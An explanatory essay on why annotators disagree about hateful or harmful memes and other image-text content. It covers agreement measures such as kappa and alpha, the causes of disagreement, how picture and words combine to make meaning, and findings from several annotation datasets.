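# Why annotators disagree about harm and ethics in image-text content

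## What do annotators do with an image-text item, and how is their disagreement measured?

An image-text item is a picture and the words on or beside it, which people judge as a unit. Memes are the most familiar kind, but captioned photographs and pictured moral situations also count. Researchers and online platforms ask people called annotators to follow written instructions and label each item with a category such as hateful or harmless. Annotators often label the same item differently. Some of these differences are mistakes, but others remain even when annotators work carefully, because one reasonable reader can find a joke about a group of people cruel while another finds it affectionate.

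In an invented example, an annotator sees a photograph of an old man leaning close to the screen of a supermarket self-checkout and squinting. The caption reads "Live footage from our IT department." The photograph shows an ordinary scene, and the caption could accompany almost any picture. Their joint meaning is the joke they make only in combination, and the annotator has to decide whether that joke demeans old people.

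### From instructions to a released label

Before anyone judges the meme, the project team writes a list of labels and guidelines on when to use each. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) recommend testing both on a small batch with many difficult cases, since changing the rules late can force annotators to start over. In the pilot for *FigSIM* (2026), a collection of memes about suicide, four annotators independently labeled two batches of 50 memes, then met to discuss their differences and refine the scheme. A pilot with the self-checkout meme might reveal that the guidelines list race and religion but omit age.

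In the main round, each annotator labels the meme without consulting the others. This matters because once annotators have discussed a case, their agreement no longer shows that other people could reproduce the labels from the written instructions (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*).

Suppose two of three annotators label an item "demeaning" and the third labels it "harmless". The team will usually record the majority label, "demeaning". If it releases only that label, users of the dataset can't see that one annotator disagreed. It could instead release the individual votes or the label distribution, here two thirds to one third.

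When there are more than two labels, three annotators can each choose a different one, leaving no majority. One remedy is adjudication, which means passing the item to another, usually more expert, annotator. *MemeReaCon* (2025), which tests how well AI models understand memes in the posts where they appeared, had a senior annotator settle these cases. *IRON-Meme* (2026) dropped them. Its three annotators recorded which social groups each meme depicted and in what roles, and they agreed fully on 31% of 1,410 memes and by majority on another 48%. The final analysis excluded the remaining fifth, presumably the hardest memes to interpret. Agreement looks low partly because the annotators had 38 identity labels to choose from, whereas hate speech projects often have two.

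Leaving out items that annotators disagreed on can be hard for outsiders to notice. *From Explanation to Detection* (Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini, 2024) describes MAMI, a widely studied set of memes. Three crowd workers judged whether each meme was misogynous, and they were unanimous on 65% of the 10,000 training memes. The 1,000 test memes, however, include only unanimous ones, so test scores don't measure how a model handles memes that people disagree on. Klie and colleagues examined publications on labeled text datasets and found that 46% described how they arrived at their labels unclearly or not at all, while 34% used majority voting and 14% had someone curate the labels by hand. The sample came from leading venues, so general practice may well be worse.

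The labels matter because they affect other systems. Social media companies train their filters on labeled posts, and a filter trained on the self-checkout meme would learn to remove jokes like it. Developers also use labels to train and test vision-language models, AI models that take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) point out in *Rethinking Ground Truth* that most benchmarks for harmful image-text content, including the Hateful Memes Challenge, keep a single label per item. A model that called the self-checkout meme harmless would be marked wrong on such a benchmark, even though one in three annotators agreed.

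### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is raw agreement, which can be the share of items on which all annotators give the same label or the share of label pairs that match. These two figures are equal when there are two annotators but can differ when there are three. In the MAMI training set, all three annotators agreed on 65% of memes. The rest were two-to-one splits, in which one of the three pairs matches, so about 77% of all pairs match. A paper could correctly report either figure as raw agreement.

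Raw agreement also includes luck. Two annotators who flipped coins to choose between "hateful" and "harmless" would match on about half of all memes. Cohen's kappa, a score for two annotators, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is raw agreement. "Expected" is the agreement that would result if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept their own overall proportion of each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

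Suppose two annotators label 100 memes and agree on 80, both saying "hateful" for 20 and "harmless" for 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each annotator labeling a different 10 "hateful". Each has therefore used "hateful" 30 times and "harmless" 70 times. The agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

In a second collection, hateful memes are rare. The annotators agree on "hateful" for only 2 items and on "harmless" for 78, and they split on the other 20 as before. Each annotator therefore uses "hateful" 12 times and "harmless" 88 times. The agreement expected by chance rises to about 0.79, just below the observed 0.80, so kappa falls to about 0.05.

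| | Hateful memes common | Hateful memes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "hateful" | 20 | 2 |
| Both say "harmless" | 60 | 78 |
| Only one says "hateful" | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected agreement | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Alpha | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Agreement on "hateful" | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Agreement on "harmless" | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Statisticians have long called this drop the kappa paradox, but Artstein and Poesio think the low score is justified. Reliable annotators must be able to tell the categories apart, and when one category dominates, people can agree most of the time without being able to do so. Rearranging their algebra shows that when both annotators use "hateful" equally often, kappa equals the chance that the second says "hateful" when the first did, minus the chance that the second says "hateful" when the first said "harmless". In the first collection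 that is 20 in 30 minus 10 in 70, or about 0.52. In the second it is 2 in 12 minus 10 in 88, or about 0.05, so knowing that one annotator found a meme hateful barely helps predict what the other will say.

Some researchers prefer a coefficient called AC1, which stays higher than kappa when one label dominates. But AC1 rests on a different model of chance, and *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) relays a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke against simply substituting it for kappa. In a project meant to find rare harmful items, I would not want a higher AC1 to hide a low kappa.

 

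A simpler safeguard is to report agreement for each label separately. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* defines this as twice the number of items that both annotators gave a label, divided by the total number of times the two used that label. In the last two rows of the table, agreement on "harmless" barely changes between the collections, while agreement on "hateful" drops sharply.

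Kappa scores therefore cannot be compared directly between datasets with different shares of harmful items. A team that searched for hateful memes could report a kappa of 0.52, and a team that sampled a platform at random could report 0.05, even if their annotators disagreed on the same number of memes.

Two other scores appear often in work on memes. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators by averaging agreement over all pairs. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated when some labels are missing, and on graded scales it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, calls alpha mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators with complete data. This is not quite exact, because alpha pools everyone's labels to estimate chance agreement, whereas Cohen's kappa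 keeps each annotator's proportions separate. The difference is usually small, as the table suggests, and alpha is just as sensitive to rare labels.

Many researchers treat a score of 0.8 as good and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, but Klie and colleagues note that these cutoffs have no theoretical foundation. The question asked can affect agreement as much as the material does. Ruiz and colleagues found that when annotators answered five questions about the same 300 TikTok posts, alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political and 0.48 for whether it was intolerant. Intolerance is probably harder to judge, but part of the gap may come from how often annotators answered "yes" to each question.

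A high agreement score also doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio observe that two witnesses who share a prejudice can agree and both be wrong. All three annotators for *IRON-Meme* were students aged 24. Three such annotators might all call the self-checkout meme harmless, and kappa would not show whether pensioners would label it differently.

### Four causes of disagreement

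An agreement score gives the amount of disagreement and leaves its cause open. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, proposed four causes, and the self-checkout meme could split annotators through any of them:

- Careless work: an annotator reads the caption, skips the photograph and clicks "harmless".
- Ambiguity: the target of the joke could be the old man or a hopeless IT department.
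- Missing information: the meme would read differently if the man's own colleagues had posted it for his retirement.
- Subjectivity: everyone sees a joke about old people and technology, but they differ on whether such a joke demeans anyone.

A trained linguist read 2,574 English tweets on which five crowd workers had disagreed about offensiveness, to see how common each cause of disagreement was. The linguist attributed the disagreement mainly to subjectivity in 1,699 tweets, ambiguity in 503, missing information in 360 and careless work in 12.

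The ranking is informative, but the exact shares are less certain. The dataset's creators had already screened out poor workers. About 40% of the tweets had more than one plausible cause, and a second linguist who checked 200 of them reached a kappa of only 0.59 with the first. A more basic problem is that the linguists inferred the causes from the tweets instead of asking the people who had voted. They could spot an obvious mistake this way, but they couldn't distinguish a careless vote on a borderline tweet from a real opinion.

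Other evidence suggests that 12 in 2,574 is too low for annotation in general. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Some apparent differences between people would therefore also appear if the same person were asked twice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports an intermediate figure for error. In two datasets where people compared or rated AI answers, annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. All of this evidence comes from text, so the proportions may differ for memes.

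Xu and Jurgens add that task design, which the four causes do not emphasize, is also a source of disagreement. Vague guidelines, a confusing interface or a finely graded scale can each make annotators disagree about an item they would mostly agree on under another design.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators that reflect defensible readings or values rather than error. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid. The definition covers differences caused by subjectivity and most ambiguity, but not those caused by careless work. Missing information falls in between. Two annotators who guess differently about who posted the self-checkout meme are both reasonable, but one more line of context might lead them to agree.

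The distinction affects what a team should do with its votes. If every item has one true label, all variation is noise to reduce. When several labels can be defensible, random slips are still noise, but some of the variation is worth keeping, so some researchers train models on the whole label distribution. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats whether to assume a single true label as a choice about what to measure, which a team should make when designing the task.

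### Applying a rule or giving a view

That choice depends largely on the question annotators receive. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a fixed rule whether or not they agree with it, while in descriptive annotation they give their own view. For the self-checkout meme, a prescriptive question might be "Does this meme mock people for a characteristic on the attached list?" and a descriptive one might be "Do you personally find this meme demeaning?"

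Disagreement means different things under the two questions. When annotators apply a fixed rule, a split vote means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the team should find out which. When the team wanted opinions, a split vote may be the finding, although some of the answers may still be careless.

Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

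| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Differences in label frequency cannot explain this gap, because the agreement expected by chance, calculated from the two columns, was similar in all three groups (about 0.67, 0.71 and 0.68). The detailed guidelines caused the gap, but this shows only that the annotators could apply someone else's view of hate speech, not that they had come to share one themselves.

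The group with the short definition is the most instructive for readers of dataset papers, because its annotators were supposed to follow a rule but agreed no more than people giving their own opinions. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. With so little guidance, the annotators given the short definition apparently relied on their own judgment. Labels collected this way are a poor guide to any particular policy, and they also measure opinion poorly because they were not collected as a survey.

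## How does combining a picture with words allow different readings?

Annotators have to work out what an image-text item means before they can apply any rule to it, and that includes deciding how the picture relates to the words. Two annotators can therefore apply the same definition of hate carefully and still choose different labels, because they interpreted the item differently.

### Hateful memes made from harmless parts

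Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, describe a photograph of a skunk captioned "love the way you smell today". The photograph and the sentence are each harmless, but together they make an insult. The same sentence over a picture of roses is a compliment, and the skunk photograph captioned "skunks have a very particular smell" is a remark about animals.

The insult is a joint meaning because neither the picture nor the words convey it alone. Some scholars of signs and images call this "meaning multiplication", an idea *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) traces to the critic Roland Barthes. The other two versions are benign confounders, harmless items made by replacing only the picture or only the words of a hateful one. For the self-checkout meme, one might show a young woman squinting at the same screen. The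 joke would still be about the IT department but would no longer involve old people.

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook collected 10,000 memes to test whether AI models could interpret a picture and its words together. They defined hate as a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex, disability or immigration status. An attack could be violent or dehumanizing speech, a claim that a group is inferior, a call to exclude or segregate it, or mockery of a hate crime. Attacks on terrorist groups did not count as hate, nor did insults to celebrities that had nothing to do with a protected characteristic. Age is not among the characteristics they name, so the self-checkout meme would probably not count as hate, even if an annotator found it cruel.

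The team started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and narrowed them to 162,000 distinct memes. It then removed memes that were not in English, that showed things like nudity or calls to violence, or that contained slurs, because a slur is hateful without any picture. About 46,000 candidates remained. To avoid copyright problems, annotators rebuilt the memes with licensed stock photographs that preserved the original meaning, and dropped a meme if they found no suitable photograph. This probably removed many jokes that depend on one particular face or a famous picture. If so, the dataset has fewer references that only some readers recognize.

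A different set of annotators, from an outside company, then rated the rebuilt memes after four hours of training and three practice rounds with feedback. Three of them rated each meme as definitely hateful, not sure or definitely not hateful. However, the paper also mentions five annotations per meme, and its example of a severe split, two votes against three, requires five. When agreement was good, the team kept the majority label. Experts decided the serious splits, and the team discarded any meme on which the experts also disagreed.

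For each hateful meme, annotators looked separately for a replacement picture and replacement words that would make it harmless. If no new caption could do so, the picture was hateful by itself. When annotators found no suitable picture, it is less certain that the words were hateful by themselves, because such a picture might still exist.

Cohen's kappa for the hatefulness ratings was 0.684. A separate group of trained annotators later labeled the test memes and matched the official label only 84.7% of the time, even though experts had checked every test meme and the team had already discarded the cases its experts could not settle. Because the test set is split about evenly between hateful and harmless memes, this agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.69.

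That share would probably be lower for ordinary posts, because most of the test memes are one small change away from the opposite label. Of those memes, 40% are hateful only when the picture and words are read together, and another 40% are benign confounders.

### Can separate scores for the picture and the words find the hateful meme?

With benign confounders, a reader can't identify the insult from the picture or the caption alone. The skunk picture appears in both an insult and a harmless remark, and the caption appears in both an insult and a compliment.

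Judging the picture and the words separately and then combining the verdicts does not help either. The skunk, the roses and the caption are each harmless on their own, so the insult and the compliment get the same two verdicts, and no rule based only on those verdicts can tell them apart.

Numerical scores are more flexible. Adding a picture score to a text score can label a meme and both its confounders correctly. If the skunk and "love the way you smell today" each get 1 point, the roses and the remark about skunks each get 0, and a total of 2 counts as an insult, all three memes get the right label. Hessel and Lee show that with one yes-or-no feature for the picture and one for the words, a sum can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible labeling rules.

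The two exceptions are rules in which the label depends on whether the features match. Kiela and colleagues' second example, a tumbleweed with the caption "look how many people love you", can be used to build such a case. The skunk and tumbleweed memes are both insults, but most of the sting goes if they swap pictures. (A determined reader might still find something unkind in telling a skunk how many people love it.) To label all four combinations correctly, a sum would have to satisfy these conditions:

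- skunk + "smell" caption is above the cutoff
- tumbleweed + "love" caption is above the cutoff
- skunk + "love" caption is at or below the cutoff
- tumbleweed + "smell" caption is at or below the cutoff

Adding the first two lines shows that the four scores total more than twice the cutoff, but adding the last two shows that the same scores total at most twice the cutoff, so no choice of scores works.

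Adding separate scores for the picture and the text also did poorly in practice. When Kiela and colleagues averaged the outputs of a picture model and a text model, the result was right on 63.2% of test memes, against 62.8% for the text model alone. The best model that processed the two together reached 69.5%. Those models date from 2020, but the problem with averaging is more general. A picture model has to score a new photograph without seeing its caption, and nothing about a skunk by itself suggests hatefulness.

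It is less clear how often joint meaning matters in everyday posts. Hessel and Lee built the best models they could for seven tasks, using posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, then replaced each model's predictions with the closest sum of a picture score and a text score. On six of the seven tasks, performance barely dropped. Hessel and Lee leave open whether those tasks rarely require anyone to combine picture and words or the models had not learned to do it. In the Hateful Memes dataset, joint meaning can decide a label, but the team built the dataset around such cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

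### How one part changes the intent of the other

Harmless words and a harmless picture can be hateful together, but other combinations are also possible. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) label the text, the picture and the pair separately as hateful or harmless, which makes eight patterns. In four of them, the pair is hateful exactly when at least one part is. In the other four, shown below, the combination changes the intent.

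| Text alone | Picture alone | Together | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Hateful | Hate emerges from the pair |
| Hateful | Harmless | Harmless | The picture neutralizes the text |
| Harmless | Hateful | Harmless | The text neutralizes the picture |
| Hateful | Hateful | Harmless | The pair reverses the apparent intent |

One item from Sun and colleagues pairs a cheerful photograph of people with a caption about "weeds in the white roses". They label it racist because they take the weeds to stand for people who are not white. In another item, someone reposts a meme that threatens transgender people and adds a caption condemning it as violence. The meme is hateful by itself, but the caption makes the post a protest against it.

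Annotators can easily disagree about items like these. An annotator who does not connect the weeds with anyone in the photograph will see a gardening metaphor, and one who skims the second post may notice the threat but miss the protest.

Three annotators from a pool of ten graduate students judged each pair, choosing between "not hateful" and five kinds of hate. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.59. Filtering raised it to 0.94 in the published dataset. The team removed 2,593 of 8,438 items for lack of consensus, then another 276 because the majority verdict did not match the item's intended meaning. Annotators can therefore agree with one another and still read an item differently from its maker.

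The dataset has two other limits. AI models wrote many of the captions to fit a chosen pattern, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how common each pattern is online. AI models also supplied the separate labels for text and picture, which annotators could see while they judged the pair. In a check on 500 new items without these labels, kappa was 0.57, so the labels barely affected agreement. They could still have pushed all the annotators toward the same answer on some items, which comparing kappas would not necessarily reveal.

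### From seeing a meme to judging it

The patterns describe what can happen to an item's meaning. To see where two readers might part ways, it helps to break the reading into smaller inferences. For the self-checkout meme, a reader has to:

1. see what is depicted, an old man squinting at a screen;
2. identify the people and symbols, and decide, for example, whether he is a customer or an employee;
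3. recall the reference, here a familiar kind of joke in which "live footage" introduces a picture of something else;
4. link the words to the picture, so that the man stands for the IT department;
5. infer the maker's stance, which could be contempt for old people, frustration with the department or affection for a colleague;
6. apply a norm about what counts as demeaning.

People may decide what stance a meme takes before they notice its details. For example, someone who expects hostility from the account that posted it may assume the meme is hostile and then notice the details that fit that reading.

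*M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) uses a similar but longer list of ten dimensions, drawn from earlier research on memes. These include the visible text and objects, the scene, background knowledge, the mapping of one thing onto another, the overall intent and toxicity. *M-QUEST* also adds emotion, the community that a meme addresses or attacks, and the element of the meme that viewers identify with. This last dimension could matter for the self-checkout meme, since a viewer who identifies with the old man may take the joke differently from one who identifies with the frustrated office worker.

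Annotators who differ at any step in interpreting a meme can label it differently. Under Kiela and colleagues' definition, a meme that attacks a terrorist organization is allowed, while one that equates terrorists with a religious or ethnic group is hateful. Two annotators could therefore both apply the rule correctly and choose opposite labels because they identified the figures in the picture differently.

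Readers can also disagree because only some of them know a reference. Sun and colleagues describe a meme that complains about too much soap in the dishwasher. They label it sexist because "dishwasher" is also a slang insult for women. Readers who don't know the slang will see only a complaint about an appliance, even if they reread it.

Readers can also see a connection between a picture and its caption where none exists. De Giorgis and colleagues discuss a meme with a disturbing sexual caption over a photograph of a small marsupial. The animal had no meaningful connection to the words, but the AI models they tested produced interpretations that linked the two, partly because the animal looked friendly. People may be better at recognizing when a picture is random, but an annotator who assumes that every picture is there for a reason could make the same mistake.

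The maker's stance is often the hardest thing to establish, because people repeat hateful material to endorse it, mock it or report it. In another example from De Giorgis and colleagues, a meme describes places at a camp set aside "just for them". Two of the models interpreted this as a sign of inclusion, and others as an ironic comment on segregation.

Even readers who interpret a meme the same way can apply different norms. One may object to its rude tone and another only to intolerant content. *Beyond Hate* (2026) makes this distinction in labeling memes.

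Small differences between readers add up quickly over a chain like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two readers have a 95% chance of making the same inference at each of the first five steps, and that agreeing at one step has no effect on agreeing at the next. The chance that they agree at all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

A picture can also reduce disagreement by making the meaning clearer. A photograph can show who "they" refers to in a caption, or make sarcasm obvious. If the picture raised the two readers' chance of sharing each inference to 98%, they would share the whole chain 90% of the time.

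A small difference in clarity could determine whether adding a picture to a caption makes readers agree more or less about its meaning. If the caption alone required three inferences, each shared with probability 0.95, two readers would share the full reading 86% of the time. If the picture added two more inferences without making any clearer, that figure would fall to 77%. If it also raised the probability for each inference to 0.98, the figure would rise to 90%. Agreement would stay at 86% if the probability for each inference were about 0.97.

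| Invented case | Inferences | Chance of sharing each | Chance of sharing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 3 | 0.95 | 86% |
| With a picture that clarifies nothing | 5 | 0.95 | 77% |
| With a picture that clarifies each inference | 5 | 0.98 | 90% |

In practice, inferences are not independent, since someone who misses a reference will probably misjudge the stance too. Different readings also don't always lead to different labels. If there were two labels, and readers who made different inferences still chose the same one half the time while readers who made the same inferences always agreed, the 77% in the table would become 89% agreement. The direction of the effect therefore has to be measured, and it may differ from one kind of picture to another.

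Some evidence suggests that agreement varies with what annotators have to infer. For *Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task on Fine Grained Hateful Memes*, Mathias, Nie and colleagues (2021) asked trained professional moderators to re-examine the hateful memes in Kiela and colleagues' dataset. Three moderators labeled each meme with the kind of group it attacked and the type of attack, such as mocking, contempt or dehumanization. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the group and 0.66 for the type of attack. Identifying the target seems easier than identifying how it is being attacked, although the moderators also had more types of attack than kinds of group to choose from, and some of those types overlap.

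*AHA-Memes* (2026), a collection of 5,000 Arabic memes, has a similar pattern with higher agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for whether a meme was hateful, 0.75 for the type of attack and 0.67 for whether a harmless meme was humorous, sarcastic or something else. Differences in how often annotators used each label may explain part of the drop. Still, the kappa of 0.91 shows that annotators can agree very closely on whether memes are hateful, even though a meme's meaning may depend on both picture and words.

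### Which features go with disagreement?

The inferences suggest where to look for disagreement, but they don't identify which memes will cause it. Rizzi and colleagues tried to identify these memes using the MAMI training set, which crowd workers had judged for misogyny with an agreement of 0.58 (Fleiss' kappa).

For every word in the captions and every object in the pictures, Rizzi and colleagues calculated an Element Disagreement Score:

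EDS(e) = P(agreement | e) − P(no agreement | e)

P(agreement | e) is the share of memes containing element e on which all three workers agreed, and P(no agreement | e) is the share on which they did not. Despite its name, the score rises with agreement. It is 1 if the workers were unanimous on every meme containing the element and −1 if they were unanimous on none.

The natural point of comparison is about 0.30, not 0. The workers were unanimous on 65% of all memes, so an element unrelated to disagreement would score about 0.65 − 0.35.

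Fourteen tags from a commercial image recognition service described the pictures. Their scores ranged from 0.49 for crockery to 0.00 for dishwashers, meaning that the workers were unanimous on about 75% of memes showing crockery and 50% of those showing a dishwasher. Agreement was slightly higher than average for nudity (0.46) and close to average for "woman" (0.26). Rizzi and colleagues conclude that the tags are only weakly related to agreement. Compared with the baseline of 0.30, though, workers disagreed more than usual about memes showing a dishwasher. One possible reason is that some workers saw a sexist stereotype about housework, while others just saw a kitchen.

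Scores for words varied much more. "Whale" and "flu" scored 1.00, while "market" scored −0.64 and "fetish" −0.60. Rizzi and colleagues connect "market" with the phrase "sexual marketplace". Critics consider the phrase misogynous because it treats relationships as transactions, while some of its users say it describes women's power. That disagreement would be about stance and norms more than about what the words mean.

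The score of any single word is weak evidence, because Rizzi and colleagues included words that appeared as few as ten times. A word would score −0.64 if it appeared in 11 memes and the workers were unanimous on 2 of them. A word with no connection to disagreement that appeared in ten memes would still have about a 1% chance of scoring 1.00, so in a long enough list, a few words will do so by luck.

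Rizzi and colleagues ran a stricter test by using the scores to predict disagreement on new memes. They calculated the scores from 90% of the memes and tested them on the remaining 10%, combining the scores of all the elements in a meme by sum, mean, median or minimum. They measured success with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the right memes with fewer false alarms. They averaged F1 over the memes with and without full agreement.

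| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Best method using words only | 0.53 |
| Best method using picture tags only | 0.52 |
| Best method using both | 0.55 |
| CLIP, an AI model trained on pictures and text | 0.52 |

None of these methods did well, since flipping a coin for each meme would score about 0.49. Using both the picture and the words helped only slightly. The best method's F1 for the memes that divided the workers was 0.42.

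Disagreement may still follow patterns that this method cannot detect. Its fourteen tags leave out almost everything a person would notice in a picture, including facial expressions and who is doing what to whom. The method also scores each element separately and then combines the scores, so it cannot represent how a particular picture changes what a word means. The words in "Love the way you smell today" would contribute the same scores over a picture of a skunk as over a picture of roses.

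Two memes in the collection have identical text but different pictures. Two of three workers called the first misogynous, while all three votes on the second were for harmless. The pair closely resembles a hateful meme and its benign confounder, though nobody designed it that way. The picture probably explains the different labels, but each meme had only three votes, possibly from different workers, so chance could account for some of the difference.

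Annotators can also disagree about pictures without captions. In *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), at least two annotators independently judged whether each of 13,124 AI-generated pictures was hateful. The pictures used cats, pigs and other characters to represent human groups. The first two annotators agreed 96.0% of the time, but alpha was only 0.562 because nearly all the pictures were hateful.

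Most of the 521 disagreements between annotators came from ambiguous visual cues, such as a choice of color or an animal's clothing, where the hateful intent was unclear. Explicit props and settings, such as a noose or a slave market, rarely caused disagreement. After a third annotator voted, about two thirds of the disputed pictures were labeled hateful, so these were not simply harmless pictures that one annotator had misread.

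This fits the idea that a picture can either resolve an ambiguity or add one. A noose leaves little doubt about the maker's stance, while a colored shirt may or may not refer to a stereotype. The evidence applies only indirectly to memes, because the annotators did not judge these pictures together with captions. They had also seen the human scenes or descriptions on which the pictures were based, so they knew which stereotype to look for. People who hadn't seen these would probably have missed some of the subtler cues and might have disagreed more often.

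## Do annotators disagree more about image-text content than about text alone?

A picture can add possible interpretations to a caption or supply context that rules some out. Annotators may therefore disagree more about image-text content than about text alone if pictures mostly add interpretations, or less if they mostly rule them out.

Papers on memes tend to favor the first hypothesis. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (Botelho, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) describes combinations of text and images as often harder to decipher than text alone. Testing this would require comparable annotators to judge the same items with and without the picture. Few studies come close to doing this, and the one that seems most relevant reports a result that makes no sense as written.

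### Hateful tweets with pictures

Botelho and colleagues ran that study themselves, using tweets from MMHS150K, a collection of 150,000 English tweets that each contain text and an image. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection in Multimodal Publications* (2019) describes how the tweets were originally labeled. Three crowd workers judged each tweet after seeing a definition of hate speech and some examples, choosing between "no attack" and five kinds of attack, such as racist or sexist. Their kappa was only 0.15. Some workers labeled tweets just by spotting slurs, so the image didn't affect those labels.

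Botelho and colleagues recruited new annotators to label 5,000 of these tweets again. They picked half of the tweets at random and found the other half by searching for 17 terms, such as "illegal" and "caravan", that often accompany covert hate. The annotators had all labeled online hate before, and each completed at least four weeks of training. Two annotators used a detailed codebook to sort each tweet into one of four categories: hateful, counterspeech (a response that undermines hate or supports its targets), reclaimed (a slur that people use about their own group) and none of these. Kappa was 0.40 this time, and an expert settled every disagreement.

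Both sets of annotators saw the pictures, so the pictures cannot explain the rise from 0.15 to 0.40. The training, codebook, categories and mix of tweets all changed, and any of them could have contributed.

Agreement before the expert stepped in varied widely between categories:

| Final label | Share of tweets | Initial agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 68.8% |
| Hateful | 37.0% | 29% |
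| Reclaimed | 7.3% | 14% |
| Counterspeech | 2.3% | 15% |

Botelho and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to missing context, since a tweet and its picture often don't show who is speaking or what they are responding to. But the comparison also holds hateful tweets to a stricter standard. Weighted by the size of each category, the four rates average 49%, and the annotators disagreed about at least one label on 51% of tweets. The rates therefore seem to count only tweets on which the annotators agreed about every label. They had to agree on one decision for a tweet in the "none" category but on three for a hateful tweet, because they also recorded whether the hate was explicit and whether they had relied on the text, the image or both.

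The extra decisions probably explain only part of the gap. In the 502 tweets the team set aside to test AI models, annotators agreed on the category 54% of the time, about 5 points above the 49%. Even if all of those 5 points came from the hateful, reclaimed and counterspeech tweets, agreement on the category alone in that group would be about 37%.

The kappa of 0.40 is hard to reconcile with these figures. If the annotators used the four categories about as often as the final labels suggest, 54% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.20. Botelho and colleagues don't specify which label the 0.40 is for. It may be for a simpler label, such as hateful or not, so the improvement on 0.15 could be smaller than it looks.

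A grounding label records whether an annotator based a verdict on the text, the image or both. Here, 61.4% of the grounding labels were "both", 37.5% were text alone and 1.1% were image alone. These percentages leave out the 2,671 tweets in the "none" category. Botelho and colleagues describe the tweets that needed both text and image as a majority of cases, but they made up 29% of the full 5,000.

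The grounding labels should allow a comparison between hate that depends on a picture and hate that is in the text. Botelho and colleagues write that annotators "agreed less" on tweets that relied on both image and text than on tweets that relied on text alone. They then take this as a sign that the richer context helps annotators clarify what a tweet expresses. But if the picture clarified the meaning, annotators should have agreed more. Either "less" is a mistake for "more", or the explanation does not fit the result.

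*Deciphering Implicit Hate* gives no figures that would show which sentence is wrong. Its labeled tweets are public on Zenodo. If the files include both annotators' original labels, anyone could calculate agreement separately for each grounding label. Until someone does, the study isn't good evidence for either hypothesis.

Even a corrected sentence would not isolate the effect of a picture, because annotators judged every tweet with its picture. Tweets whose text is enough to convey hate probably differ in other ways from tweets whose text is not. They may contain more slurs, for example. Annotators agreed more about implicit hate than explicit hate, even though one might expect tweets with slurs to be easier to agree on. Botelho and colleagues suggest this may be because the codebook explained implicit hate at greater length, or because annotators couldn't tell a hateful slur from a reclaimed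 one without knowing who had posted it.

The team also found that AI models did worse on tweets the annotators had disagreed about. The best text-only model's F1 score fell from 0.875 on tweets with initial agreement to 0.682 on disputed ones, and an image-only model's score fell from 0.758 to 0.398. Disputed tweets may be harder to interpret, but their labels are also less certain because a single expert decided each one. Botelho and colleagues examined the errors of the model that used both text and picture and concluded that its answer was better than the official label in 25% of them.

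That model scored 0.692 on disputed tweets, 0.01 above the text-only model. With only 230 such tweets, that difference is too small to show that the pictures made the tweets less ambiguous.

### The same items with and without pictures

Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, varied what annotators saw, though the task was to guess people's demographics, not judge harm. They collected 100 Twitter profiles and showed each in three versions: one with only the display name and description, one with only the profile picture and cover photo, and one with everything except the exact username. Five crowd workers guessed the user's age, race and gender from each version.

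Jiang and Vosoughi measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when all the votes for an item are the same and rises as they spread out:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of votes that each label received. With two labels and five annotators, the entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for a four-to-one vote and 0.97 for a three-to-two vote.

Whether workers saw only text, only pictures or the whole profile made no detectable difference to their agreement on age or race. On gender, agreement when workers saw only text differed from agreement when they saw only pictures (p = 0.01) or the whole profile (p = 0.03). Jiang and Vosoughi do not say in their written results which was higher. They call images "more polarizing" than text, which could mean that pictures divided workers or that pictures pushed everyone toward a firm answer.

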